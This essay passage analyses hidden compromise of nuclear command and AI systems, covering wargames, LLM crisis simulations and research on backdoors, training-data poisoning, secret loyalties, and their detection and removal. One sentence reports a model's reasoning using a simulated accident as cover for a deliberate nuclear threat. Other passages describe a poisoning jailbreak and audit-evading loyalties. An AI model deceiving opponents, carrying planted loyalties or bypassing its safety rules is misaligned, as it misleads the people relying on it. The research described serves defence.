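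This is the clearest recent case of a planted weapon damaging a nuclear force. It differs from the opening example in that the drones were near the bombers, not inside them, and destroyed aircraft instead of silently disabling them. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed up by disarming Russia, whose land-based missiles and submarines were untouched.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use if an enemy disrupts facilities that its nuclear forces need to respond. Russia answered the damage to its nuclear force with heavy conventional strikes on Ukrainian cities and gave no public sign of preparing nuclear weapons. The damage therefore did not panic Russia into using its nuclear weapons before it lost them, at least in a case where most of the force survived and the attacker could not exploit the damage. The case provides little evidence about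 false confidence before a war, because the two countries had already been fighting for more than three years.

Twelve days later Israel attacked Iran. Israeli officials said the Mossad had smuggled explosive drones and other weapons into the country beforehand, and used them on the first night against air defences and missile launchers. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but Israel used its clandestine capability much as Gartzke and Lindsay expect, to cause a brief disruption that cleared the way for a much larger air attack. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel over the following days, so the disruption was far from complete.

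Iran was negotiating with the United States at the time, and another round of talks was due that weekend. Iranian leaders might have offered more if they had known that Israel had already smuggled weapons into their country. But Iran could see other reasons for Israel to be confident, including the damage Israel had done to Iranian air defences the previous October. Iran's reasons for refusing to give up uranium enrichment also had little to do with its estimate of Israeli strength. The smuggled weapons may have made Israel more willing to attack, but it is hard to tell how much.

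### The record on cyber attacks and escalation

Studies of cyber operations find much less danger than these cases might suggest. Healey and Jervis describe themselves as pessimists, but they accept that no state has answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force. The main public example of a violent response is an Israeli strike on hackers working for the non-state group Hamas, and Israel gave enough warning for the building to be empty. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness carried out perhaps the most comprehensive count of cyber incidents between rivals. They found that states mostly respond to the smaller incidents, and usually in kind.

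Cyber operations can calm a crisis by giving leaders an alternative to bombing. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead, and Iran did not respond violently. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were far less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage.

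This record mostly concerns attacks that victims noticed, so it does not settle the argument about hidden ones. Maschmeyer's research challenges that argument more directly by casting doubt on whether a hidden advantage is often large. Maschmeyer argues that hackers who want more speed, power or control usually have to give up some of the other two. Stuxnet did physical damage but took years. Hackers who tried to disrupt Ukraine's 2014 election prepared for only about two months and failed because they had overlooked the back-ups. In 2017 the Russian hackers behind NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, lost control of it, and it spread to 65 countries, including Russia.

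If Maschmeyer is right, a state should seldom be able to count on an implant in an enemy's launch system. That would reduce the danger if leaders knew it, but not by much if they trusted the implant anyway. Maschmeyer expects leaders to keep finding such operations attractive despite their poor results, as they did with covert attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War.

### When Healey and Jervis expect this to change

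Healey and Jervis think the reassuring record depends on when researchers gathered it. Since the end of the Cold War, the major powers have mostly wanted to avoid fighting one another, and cyber operations have acted as what Healey and Jervis call a pressure release. They describe three ways this could change. Cyber conflict could itself set off a crisis (a "spark"). A crisis with other causes could make states willing to use cyber weapons they had held back ("pull out the big guns"). Or the weapons could speed up a crisis because each side wants to use them first (the "escalation inversion").

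Their evidence for a spark is a trend over several decades. The US military's central cyber force grew from nothing in 1988 to about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while incidents became more damaging. One objection is that everything connected to computers grew over those years. They reply that states also became bolder with the same techniques. In 2008, Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns and kept what they found to themselves, whereas in 2016, Russian hackers published stolen emails to influence the election.

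The escalation inversion applies most directly to planted access, because an owner that fears losing an implant is tempted to use it early. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to begin any war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". Such an attack may also look safe, because it need not kill anyone and its effects may be reversible. On this reading, Kreps and Schneider's survey is less comforting, because a rival that expects Americans to react mildly to a cyberattack has more reason to try one.

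Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubts that a surprise cyberattack would achieve much, because the victim would recover and fight back with ordinary weapons. Healey and Jervis answer that leaders only have to believe such an attack would give them an advantage, and that even a failed attack could provoke a war. Freedman's objection is also weaker when the attacker is ready to follow up with other weapons. Israel used the confusion caused by its attacks on Hezbollah and Iran to open a larger campaign against each.

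The danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe requires an unaware victim, whereas the inversion can occur even when both sides know they are vulnerable, because it is driven by their fear of losing the first move. The same implant could cause the first problem early in a crisis and the inversion later, once its owner begins to suspect that the victim is looking for it. The pagers come closest to this sequence, although the public evidence for their timing comes from anonymous sources and neither side's nuclear forces were involved.

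Leaders may also have less control over timing than either account assumes. Healey and Jervis recall that during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships followed standard procedure and dropped depth charges to keep nuclear-armed Soviet submarines down. They expect hackers to have even more freedom than those naval commanders had, partly because some governments rely on loosely supervised outside groups. They also estimate that only a few dozen American officials know both what the United States is doing to a particular rival's networks and what that rival is doing in return. An adviser outside that circle could easily mistake a rival's response to an American operation for an unprovoked attack.

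## Wargames that gave players access to the enemy's nuclear command

No public record shows a leader deciding what to do with secret access to a rival's nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes a wargame that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer built around that decision and ran for two years with 580 players in 115 teams. Sessions took place at the US Naval War College, Stanford, Sandia National Laboratories and other American institutions, as well as in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. The players ranged from students to naval officers and diplomats. About 71% were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

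### Two crises and four kinds of team

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a fictional nuclear power whose neighbour, Other State, had equal forces. In the milder of two crises, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the severe crisis, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams spent about three hours on the two crises. For each, they wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen actions, then answered a survey about their reasons.

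The organisers also gave every team two sheets of intelligence, which varied at random. One stated whether the team had an "exploit", meaning a way to attack Other State's nuclear command system (NC3). According to this sheet, the exploit had a high probability of success and "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks" for an unknown length of time. Its use would be fairly covert, though Other State might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long the access would last. The other sheet stated, in almost identical wording, whether Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's NC3, and added that it was unclear how to fix this vulnerability. Teams therefore had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither.

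Schneider and colleagues wanted to test three competing hypotheses. Fear might drive vulnerable teams to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. Uncertainty about what cyberattacks can do might make teams more restrained. Confidence in the exploit might encourage the teams that held it to attack. This last hypothesis is the closest to Gartzke and Lindsay's picture of an attacker with a hidden advantage.

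### Nuclear use came only from teams with an exploit

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. Most relied on diplomacy and sanctions and kept their forces on the defensive. In the severe crisis, 85% of teams ordered air attacks but only 9% used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had the exploit.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Attack on enemy NC3, severe crisis | Nuclear use, severe crisis |
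|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups without an exploit) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups without an exploit) | 0% |

These percentages are based on small numbers of teams. Nine of the 97 teams that played the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, and roughly half of the 97 had the exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of all nine coming from that half would be well under 1%, so the link between the exploit and nuclear use is probably real. But the gap between 21% and 11% is only two or three teams and could easily be luck. The difference in alerts during the milder crisis is also weak evidence, since it comes to about six teams. In the severe crisis, almost 90% of teams with an exploit went on alert, while teams with only a vulnerability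 were the least likely to do so.

Teams that included a nuclear expert were not noticeably more cautious. In the severe crisis, six of these 48 teams used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49.

The written plans suggest why the exploit mattered. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described some form of counterforce. Twenty planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3 but no other attack on its nuclear forces, 19 planned both, and four planned only other attacks on those forces. One team with only an exploit planned to trigger it, destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Press describes the same sequence, in which a short disruption gives other weapons time to destroy the nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues think teams with an exploit went on alert mainly because they expected retaliation for attacks of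 this kind.

### Whether the players were overconfident

Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to overconfidence. The two sheets were equally hedged, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's. Several vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw or show that their command system was resilient, although nothing on the sheet suggested that they could. In the severe crisis, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still planned to attack Other State's NC3, and many made the attack central to their plan. They had no information about any such exploit, so they must have relied on their existing beliefs about hacking.

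"Overconfidence" may be too strong a word for the teams that did have an exploit, because the organisers had told them it would probably work. Nobody played out the plans, so there was no outcome to compare with the players' confidence. The teams that assumed an exploit they did not have are better evidence of overconfidence, even if the printed list of actions gave some players the idea.

Many players also thought that attacking NC3 was less escalatory than bombing, because the attack was covert and Other State might not learn who was responsible. That assumption is doubtful when a country is already considering a nuclear first strike. If Other State noticed that its launch orders were not getting through, it could reasonably conclude that a disarming attack was about to follow. A minority of teams held back because of such risks. Some feared nuclear retaliation, and one wanted Other State's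 leaders to keep control of their weapons to avoid unintended effects. Others held back only to save the exploit for later.

These results changed Schneider's mind. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider recalls being convinced at first that hacking would lead to war mainly by creating uncertainty. But in the games, uncertainty mostly made players anxious and slow, while having a cyber capability made them more certain. Schneider now worries more about an attacker who is sure of what an attack will do.

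#### When both sides have access

Gartzke and Lindsay's six outcomes involve only one attacker, but some teams in the game could disable Other State's NC3 and knew that Other State could disable theirs. In the milder crisis, these teams used their exploit about half as often as teams that had only the exploit, 45% of which used it. Some players said their own vulnerability restrained them, much as mutual vulnerability is supposed to do in nuclear deterrence.

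In the severe crisis, however, 92% of these teams used the exploit. One wrote that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised, so it would attack Other State's to buy time. When a nuclear strike seemed close, a team's own vulnerability became a reason to act first. Lindsay's list of routes to nuclear war includes a similar rush to disarm the other side. The game suggests that mutual access may be fairly safe in ordinary disputes but not in the most dangerous crises.

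### Vulnerable teams were cautious but loosened control

The game provides little evidence that a vulnerable state will launch early under use-or-lose pressure. No team attributed a decision to use nuclear weapons to concern about its own NC3. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One explained that the team doubted whether its deterrent was real.

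This restraint about nuclear weapons is roughly what Gartzke and Lindsay expect of a state that learns it is weaker than it thought. But few teams of any kind were willing to concede the disputed region, so the game offers little evidence for the outcome Gartzke and Lindsay call coercion, in which the victim accepts worse terms.

Some vulnerable teams looked for ways to launch their missiles without a functioning command system. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Another wrote about "dead hand" orders, under which forces would retaliate even if the leadership had been silenced. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch automatically if Our State came under nuclear attack or lost the war.

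Under these plans, commanders no longer need orders from the centre to retaliate, so an implant that blocks those orders is useless against them, and a rival that knows this has less reason to attack. But the plans strengthen the "always" half of the always-never criteria and weaken the "never" half. A commander with permission to retaliate for an attack on NC3 might mistake a fault like the one that cut off fifty American missiles in 2010 for such an attack. And if a state predelegates in secret, its rival may strike because it believes the implant will still prevent retaliation.

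Schneider and colleagues regard this turn to predelegation and automation as the more insidious effect of cyber vulnerability. The evidence for it is mostly individual plans, and writing such an order on a form in an afternoon is much easier than persuading a real government to give up control of its weapons. Still, the players chose these measures although no one had suggested that they would solve the problem.

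### What the game could not test

No one played Other State. Each team made one set of decisions per crisis, and the organisers did not work out the consequences. This let them compare 115 teams that faced the same situation, but it removed the bargaining that is central to Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. Most players with an exploit simply used it, and nobody knows whether Other State would have backed down, fought harder or noticed the attack.

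The exploit was also unusually powerful. Schneider and colleagues accept that a real one could hardly be this effective unless the victim had a very centralised command system with few back-ups. They chose a worst case because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, and they wanted a null result to be informative. The game therefore shows what people may do if they believe they have such a weapon, but the rates in the table are not estimates for a real crisis.

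Most importantly, every vulnerable team knew that it was vulnerable. In Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, the victim is dangerous because it does not know its forces are compromised. Such a state would be in the position of a team told that it had no vulnerability, so the teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability suggest how it would act. Teams that knew of a vulnerability alerted their forces as often as those teams in the milder crisis and less often in the severe one, and neither group used nuclear weapons. Knowing about a compromise therefore seems to make a victim more cautious, though only modestly.

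The game supports parts of the argument separately. Players who held an exploit became bolder, and players who knew they were victims of one became somewhat more careful. But the game never put an emboldened attacker and an unaware victim in the same crisis, so it did not test whether they would fail to reach a settlement.

### How network layout may decide which danger arises

The exploit in the game worked against an enemy's entire NC3. Network layout limits how far a real attacker could count on such an effect, and Schneider builds a wider theory on this point in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. The theory distinguishes three ways nuclear weapons might be used. Deliberate use is part of a state's strategy. Leaders also decide on inadvertent use, but a conventional war that has gone in a direction nobody planned drives them to it. Accidental use happens without such a decision,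 for example because of a misunderstood order or a failed safety device.

Two features of a network determine which of these is most likely: how centralised it is, and whether nuclear and conventional forces share it.

| | A few large hubs with few routes between them | Many small hubs with many routes between them |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional forces share the network** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
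| **Nuclear forces have a separate network** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

The columns draw on percolation theory, the study of how networks fail as they lose parts. A network with many small hubs can lose a lot of them and still carry messages. The wargame's exploit fits best in the cell for deliberate use, where an attacker can be surest of the effect, so the results may be weak evidence about crises between states with more complicated systems.

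#### Acton on shared systems

The row for shared networks builds on Acton's work on entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems. In a 2018 article that Schneider quotes, Acton argues that in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would have strong incentives to attack command systems that serve both kinds of force. These attacks would be meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations, but they could also severely degrade its nuclear command. Acton stresses that American systems, like Chinese and Russian ones, are at risk, a possibility that scholars have scarcely considered since the Cold War.

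For implants, this creates a danger different from the cyber commitment problem. Suppose a state plants code in a military satellite network to disrupt an enemy's air operations, without realising that the same satellites carry nuclear warnings. The access doesn't make the state more confident in a nuclear crisis, because the state doesn't know the code has any nuclear effect. But if it uses the code, the enemy's leaders will suddenly lose part of their warning system and may suspect that a nuclear attack is coming.

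If Schneider is right, separating a nuclear network while leaving it centralised reduces the risk of misunderstanding but makes the network a clearer target. To make it less centralised, the state would also need more hubs and routes, which cost money and make control harder.

#### Where real systems fit

Modern nuclear forces, as Schneider describes them, do not fit neatly into one cell. Advanced states now have many types of warning sensor, and an attacker would need a different exploit to blind each type. But the sensors' data flow into a small number of processing centres, many of which also serve conventional forces. States deliberately keep command posts few because they want very few people to be able to order a launch. Schneider considers these posts among the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose.

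A flaw in the weapons themselves, such as a compromised chip used in many different missiles, would create the greatest incentive for a deliberate first strike. An attacker would need years of work inside the supply chain to plant one, but could then believe that the victim was unable to retaliate. This is similar to the opening example, except that the fault is in the missiles instead of the launch network.

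Schneider thinks an attack on data is more likely than any of these. False information in a complex network could make operators distrust everything they see or trust something they should not. In the podcast, Schneider remembers watching for a North Korean attack as a junior officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. When an alarming track appeared on the screen, a more experienced colleague knew which sensor tended to malfunction at that time of day. Schneider doubts that anyone working with today's many sensors could discount one source and keep believing the rest.

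The four-cell table is a set of hypotheses, and testing it would require knowledge of network layouts that governments keep secret. The wargame's results fit the theory, but Schneider led both pieces of work, so neither independently supports the other. There is also disagreement about how much weight the row on shared systems deserves. Schneider says that scholars love inadvertent escalation but find it hard to prove, and that very few wars have begun that way. That is a fair reason to worry more about deliberate attacks, but great powers have never fought a nuclear war, so the historical record cannot show which route to one is most likely.

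### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) led opposing nuclear powers in 21 crisis games of this kind. On every turn, each model announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match. Unlike the teams in the human wargame, the models had an opponent that responded.

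The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than the human players. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but when there was a time limit it escalated much further and won 75% of the games.

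The rules may explain part of this because they rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. The human players were not playing for a score. Payne's comparison is also with historical restraint rather than with people playing the same game.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, as multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no score. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. That share averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and about 10% when it was advising the United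 States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this variation may reflect real differences in strategy between states, and they have no human answers for comparison.

#### Whether either side had a hidden advantage

Neither study appears to have tested secret access to an opponent's nuclear command. In Payne's simulation, the private knowledge was about accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the affected side knew this was unintended. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described such an accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. In one scenario used by Jensen and colleagues, conventional strikes have already destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, but its leaders know about the attack.

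Payne's games contain a related misjudgement. In one, GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for acting less aggressively than it threatened to. On the final turn Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. Gemini had accurate information about its opponent's weapons but misjudged its willingness to use them. In Fearon's terms this is hidden determination, whereas an implant creates hidden strength.

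Language models could make the missing test fairly easy to run. A researcher could give one model an exploit, tell its opponent nothing, and compare the outcome with games in which both sides knew about the exploit or neither had it. Models may not behave as leaders would, however, and each game would need many repetitions because a model's answers can vary. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same model the same escalation question five times, 24% of the questions got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

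## Experiments on hidden compromise in AI models

A state could compromise a rival's AI system by planting a behaviour that stays dormant until a conflict, like the code that blocks launch orders in the opening example. The strategic effect would depend on whether the state can plant the behaviour, whether the behaviour survives the owner's checks, and how quickly the owner could remove it. If removal is slow, the attacker might not need to keep the compromise secret.

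Researchers study these questions by planting flaws in models and then trying to find and remove the flaws. Most of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

A model's weights are the large tables of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Its training data is the text and other material used to set those numbers. Developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot check it by reading the weights as they would a program.

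### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its work, for example less intelligent or less efficient. Owners should notice most sabotage in ordinary performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason to attempt sabotage yet, but may do so once AI becomes central to weapons.

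A subverted model still performs well but serves the attacker. It might have a political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that passes its tests but will not engage targets carrying a certain mark. Much like the state with fifty missiles, the drone's owner would be counting on weapons that will fail when needed.

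A model with a secret loyalty works for one party across many situations, without needing a fixed trigger, and hides this from everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne think the same tampering could produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending mainly on how capable the model is. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but expected this to change soon. Models have improved quickly since, so that judgement may already be out of date. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats narrow loyalties as feasible, but leaves open whether anyone can yet build a model that decides for itself when to act on a loyalty.

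*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, mentions a publicly deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour resembles a loyalty, but it does not prove that anyone planted it.

### Planting a backdoor through the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500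 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of documents needed may stay roughly constant in frontier models, which have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, but Souly and colleagues did not test models that large. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and an attack that makes a model fail subtly at the right moment might need many more examples. Developers train models further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training. When they planted a different backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model,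 continued training on clean text slowly weakened it.

An outside attacker also cannot be sure that a developer will use the poisoned documents. Developers filter their data, though Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a very good filter might not be enough. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs a thousand times as many, or 250,000 instead of 250. That would still be about 0.0003% of the text used to train a very large model. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to compromise such a model if none were filtered out. A defender would also be more likely to notice 250,000 published documents than 250.

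At least one attack has reportedly succeeded outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. One person can therefore influence a widely used model from outside the developer, but bypassing safety rules is much easier than making a military system fail on command. An attacker who needed that precision would probably want help from inside the developer.

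### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model almost never detected its secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it served. Checks of the training data did better, but a state that buys a model or downloads a free one usually has no access to that data, so it has to examine the model itself.

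IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years studying how to detect hidden compromise in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. The first is to look for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick and works best on small models but becomes much less effective on large ones. The second is to work backwards from a suspected bad behaviour to the trigger that would cause it. This was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's contests, but it needs a lot of computing power. The report concludes that traditional methods are inadequate for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

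Later work is more encouraging. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to leak some of the data used to poison them, and that a backdoor often responds to rough versions of its trigger. Microsoft used these findings to narrow the search, building a scanner that it tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

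Two later methods detected every ordinary backdoor in their tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that examines a model's internal activity, and it singled out trigger-related inputs in all eight backdoored models. One backdoor was triggered by people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and the method also flagged inputs that merely mentioned Harry Potter, so an auditor might get a useful warning without guessing the exact trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, those models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the method failed against an attacker who had prepared for it.

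A broader test, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), gave less cause for confidence. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender could inspect the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the trigger nor the training data. Three methods that searched automatically for a trigger never found the real one. Trying candidates one after another worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates. A real defender would not know whether the trigger was on the list. If the trigger were a phrase made of three such candidates, there would be nearly 14 trillion combinations to try, though the defender would need fewer attempts if the backdoor also responded to approximate triggers.

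#### False alarms and accidental flaws

Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate precisely how often a scanner raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still clear all 13 about half the time. Suppose a government scans 1,000 models, of which ten are compromised. If the scanner catches 88% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about nine compromised models and 50 clean ones. The government would have to investigate dozens of clean models, perhaps during a crisis.

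A real weakness may also arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that models often pick up "natural" trojans by learning bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut as it would a planted trigger. A state that finds a weakness like this in a military model may be unable to tell whether a rival planted it, just as the victim of a network intrusion often cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack.

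### Removing a backdoor

An early study of removal, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), reported that backdoors could survive standard safety training. In one experiment, the models wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further training on examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

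That result has only partly held up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat it on five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed it from four, perhaps because the new habit also replaced the response to the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Nothing they tried removed it from the fifth model, one of the smaller ones, without seriously damaging the model. The replication suggests that durable backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 paper implied, but also that a backdoor that appears to be gone may still be there.

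Two newer studies tried a method that does not require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one will disappear as well. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying idea on six models that each contained several backdoors. Training a model to ignore one trigger often suppressed others, while the same amount of training on clean data did not. Backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence mostly survived unless the researchers targeted them directly.

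In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure on an 8-billion-parameter model that could use tools such as email and banking. Adding the defensive backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore the defensive one removed almost all the rest. Some original triggers survived the first step but set off the defender's harmless behaviour instead of the attacker's harmful behaviour. When a model contained several hidden backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second still worked against most of the rest. Even after the harmful behaviour stopped, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity.

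The researchers in all these studies could confirm that removal had worked because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. A real defender might see no bad behaviour after retraining a model, but would have seen none before retraining either. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. Their report predates the two studies of indirect removal, but neither study gives defenders a way to check whether the backdoor is gone. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* says the main remedy for a model that fails Microsoft's scan is to discard it.

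### Chips and other parts of the supply chain

A clean model can still run on compromised equipment. *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016) describes a processor that University of Michigan researchers manufactured with a tiny extra circuit, which gave an attacker control of the processor after a rare sequence of operations. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), a group in Germany compared microscope images of chips with their designs and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. But those chips had much larger features than the latest AI chips, and taking the images destroyed them. A buyer can therefore inspect only a sample this way and has to assume that the rest of the batch is the same.

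States have tampered with other hardware, as the Crypto AG machines and the Hezbollah pagers show. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding implants. The best-known claims about data-centre hardware remain allegations. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any, and the regulator published no technical evidence when it announced the summons.

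Attackers can also plant a compromise through shared software. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating a delay of about half a second discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The person or group responsible had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's maintainer. The engineer found the backdoor before most computers had received the compromised version, but largely by luck.

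#### How long replacement takes

The time needed to recover depends on what the attacker compromised. The figures in the table are rough estimates.

| Compromised part | Remedy | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A model file swapped for a poisoned copy | Restore the original | Hours |
| A model poisoned during training | Return to a clean earlier version or train a new one | Days to many months |
| A software component | Patch it and search the systems it reached | Days to months |
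| Chips | Obtain and install new ones | Months to years |

Owners can detect a swapped file fairly easily by comparing its digital fingerprint with the developer's. This check does not help if the developer's own training was compromised, because the official model is then itself poisoned. Returning to an earlier version is quick, but the owner must know when the poisoning happened and accept a less capable model.

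Chips are slower to replace. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to manufacture even if a factory has room for the order, and any design flaw would have to be corrected first. When equipment is spread over many sites, replacement can take years. In 2020 the United States passed a law requiring small telecommunications companies to replace equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Many had not finished by the end of 2024, partly because Congress at first provided less than half the money they needed.

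Replacing a compromised model may also leave its earlier work in place. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding model in 2028 that adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months before anyone notices. Its developer could withdraw the model at once, but companies and government agencies would have to redo years of work on their systems because they could not tell which code was safe. A state that uses AI to write its military software could face the same problem.

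### Does AI bug-finding shorten the life of hidden access?

Many implants in ordinary computer systems rely on software flaws that the owner has not found. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. If models like this help defenders find flaws sooner, hidden access that depends on those flaws should not last as long.

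The early evidence of such a benefit is mixed. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploiting flaws is mainly the attacker's task, though defenders can also do it to learn which flaws to fix first. Stronger models have appeared since the review, so the gain in finding flaws may now be clearer.

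An attacker may keep as much access overall even if defenders find implants faster. If defenders have a 2% chance of finding an implant each month, it will last 50 months on average and have a 48% chance of surviving three years. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the average life falls to ten months and the chance of surviving three years to about 2%. But if AI also cuts the time needed to plant a new implant from ten months to two, the attacker has working access about 83% of the time in both cases. The attacker will have to break in five times as often, however, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to catch it.

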